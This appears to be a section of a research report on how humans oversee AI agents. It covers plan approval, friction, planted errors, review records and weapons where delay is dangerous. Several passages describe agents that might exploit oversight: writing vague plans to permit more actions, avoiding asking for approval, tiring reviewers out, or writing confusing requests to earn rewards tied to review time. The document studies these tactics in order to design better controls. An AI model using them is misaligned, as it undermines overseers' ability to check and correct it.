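*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at defined points, based on an action's risk and reversibility, with fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable. This could leave reviewers more attention for the decisions that need it. But independently checked outcomes would be better evidence of reliability than a high approval rate, which may only reflect reviewers' fatigue.

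When a human approves a whole plan, the agent waits once instead of many times, so it has less reason to avoid asking. But it may benefit from writing vague plans, because they permit more actions. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Their trust is reasonable only if software compares each action with the plan, or someone later checks the agent's summary against the raw log.

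Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting an agent finish a unit of work and then reviewing all the changes together. This suits code, which the overseer can discard, but not payments. They base this suggestion on earlier research, and no experiment has tested how either kind of review affects what agents learn.

### Friction, planted errors and review records

*Friction* means making an overseer think before approving. For example, the overseer might have to write down their own answer before seeing the agent's, or say what assumption the approval depends on. The best evidence for friction is the earlier experiment on prescribing medicines, in which answering first helped people who tended to trust the AI. But people may dislike it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that let them rely on the AI too much.

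Friction also makes answers slower, which can discourage an agent from asking. In the example with the 56-second limit, which assumed an overseer who never makes mistakes, an agent would wait for a 40-second answer but act alone if friction added 20 seconds. Friction could have the opposite effect if it made a hurried overseer careful, because the agent would then wait up to 41 seconds instead of 6. It would wait 30 seconds for a careful answer, even though it would not wait 10 seconds for a hurried one. If waiting time were not discounted, designers could add friction without discouraging the agent from asking.

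*Planted errors* are wrong actions mixed in with real requests to test whether an overseer is paying attention, like the blocked dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. The share an overseer catches, unlike an approval rate, doesn't depend on how good the agent is. If careful overseers catch 80% of wrong actions and hurried ones 20%, ten planted errors will usually distinguish them, since a careful overseer would catch four or fewer less than 1% of the time. Reliably detecting a smaller change, such as a decline from 80% to 70%, would take roughly a hundred planted errors, or 10,000 requests if one in a hundred is planted.

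Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining for the overseer. They also argue that developers should train on approvals only if they check those approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. Planted errors could provide such a measure. If training gave less weight to approvals from overseers who miss many planted errors, an agent would gain less from tiring people out. Developers would have to keep the planted errors out of the training data, because each one an overseer approved would teach the agent to repeat it.

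*Review records* are easier to gather because software can collect them automatically. *Agent Reliability Profiles* proposes measuring how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject the agent's suggestions. If the records show that people approve reflexively, the agent would count as one that handles whole tasks and asks for help only when unsure, even if its settings require approval for every important action. The firm could then no longer claim that a person was really approving each step.

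These figures are easy to misread and to manipulate. Rejections also fall when an agent improves. Employees who know their employer measures review time can leave a request open while they do something else. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that firms could use the data to evaluate employees. Rewarding the agent for longer reviews would also be a mistake, because it could earn that reward by writing confusing requests.

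### When delay is dangerous

Most of these approval rules only work if the action can wait. In missile defense, a missile may hit before the crew decides, so refusing by default can lead to the deaths of the people the weapon protects. Directive 3000.09's exemption for urgent defense reflects the same problem.

The formula for silence shows why no single default works. Suppose a missile would kill 20 people on a base, while a mistaken shot would kill two people aboard a friendly jet. Firing without an answer then saves lives on average if the target has more than a 9% chance of being a missile. If a mistaken shot would instead hit an airliner carrying 200 people, the chance has to be above 91%. The crew may not know which comparison applies until the target appears.

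Prior authorization lets the battery fire in time, but the crew has to make the judgment earlier, with less information. Someone who switches the system to automatic mode at six in the evening can't know what will be in the sky at midnight. If the chance that a friendly aircraft strays into the area is 2% each hour, the chance of this happening is 11% during a six-hour authorization and about 1% during a half-hour one. Renewing permission every half hour would let the crew use more recent information, but they would have to decide 12 times in six hours and might come to renew it by habit.

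Limits on targets work only if the system identifies targets correctly, so a rule that allowed Patriot to fire only at missiles would not have saved the F-18. A limit on where the system may fire, such as a ban on automatic fire into an agreed flight corridor, could protect friendly aircraft even if the system misidentified them, but the enemy could then send missiles through the corridor.

The other rules are hard to apply when a missile is seconds away. Friction takes up time that the crew needs, and nobody can safely plant a false missile track in a battery that might fire at it. Drills can include planted errors, but crews may perform differently in combat.

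The training methods don't have this problem, because people can take an hour to judge a simulated attack that lasts 20 seconds. Decoupled approval or MONA could therefore help train a defensive system not to exploit its overseers' slowness. No published study has tested either method on a weapon, and neither would give the crew more time during a real attack.
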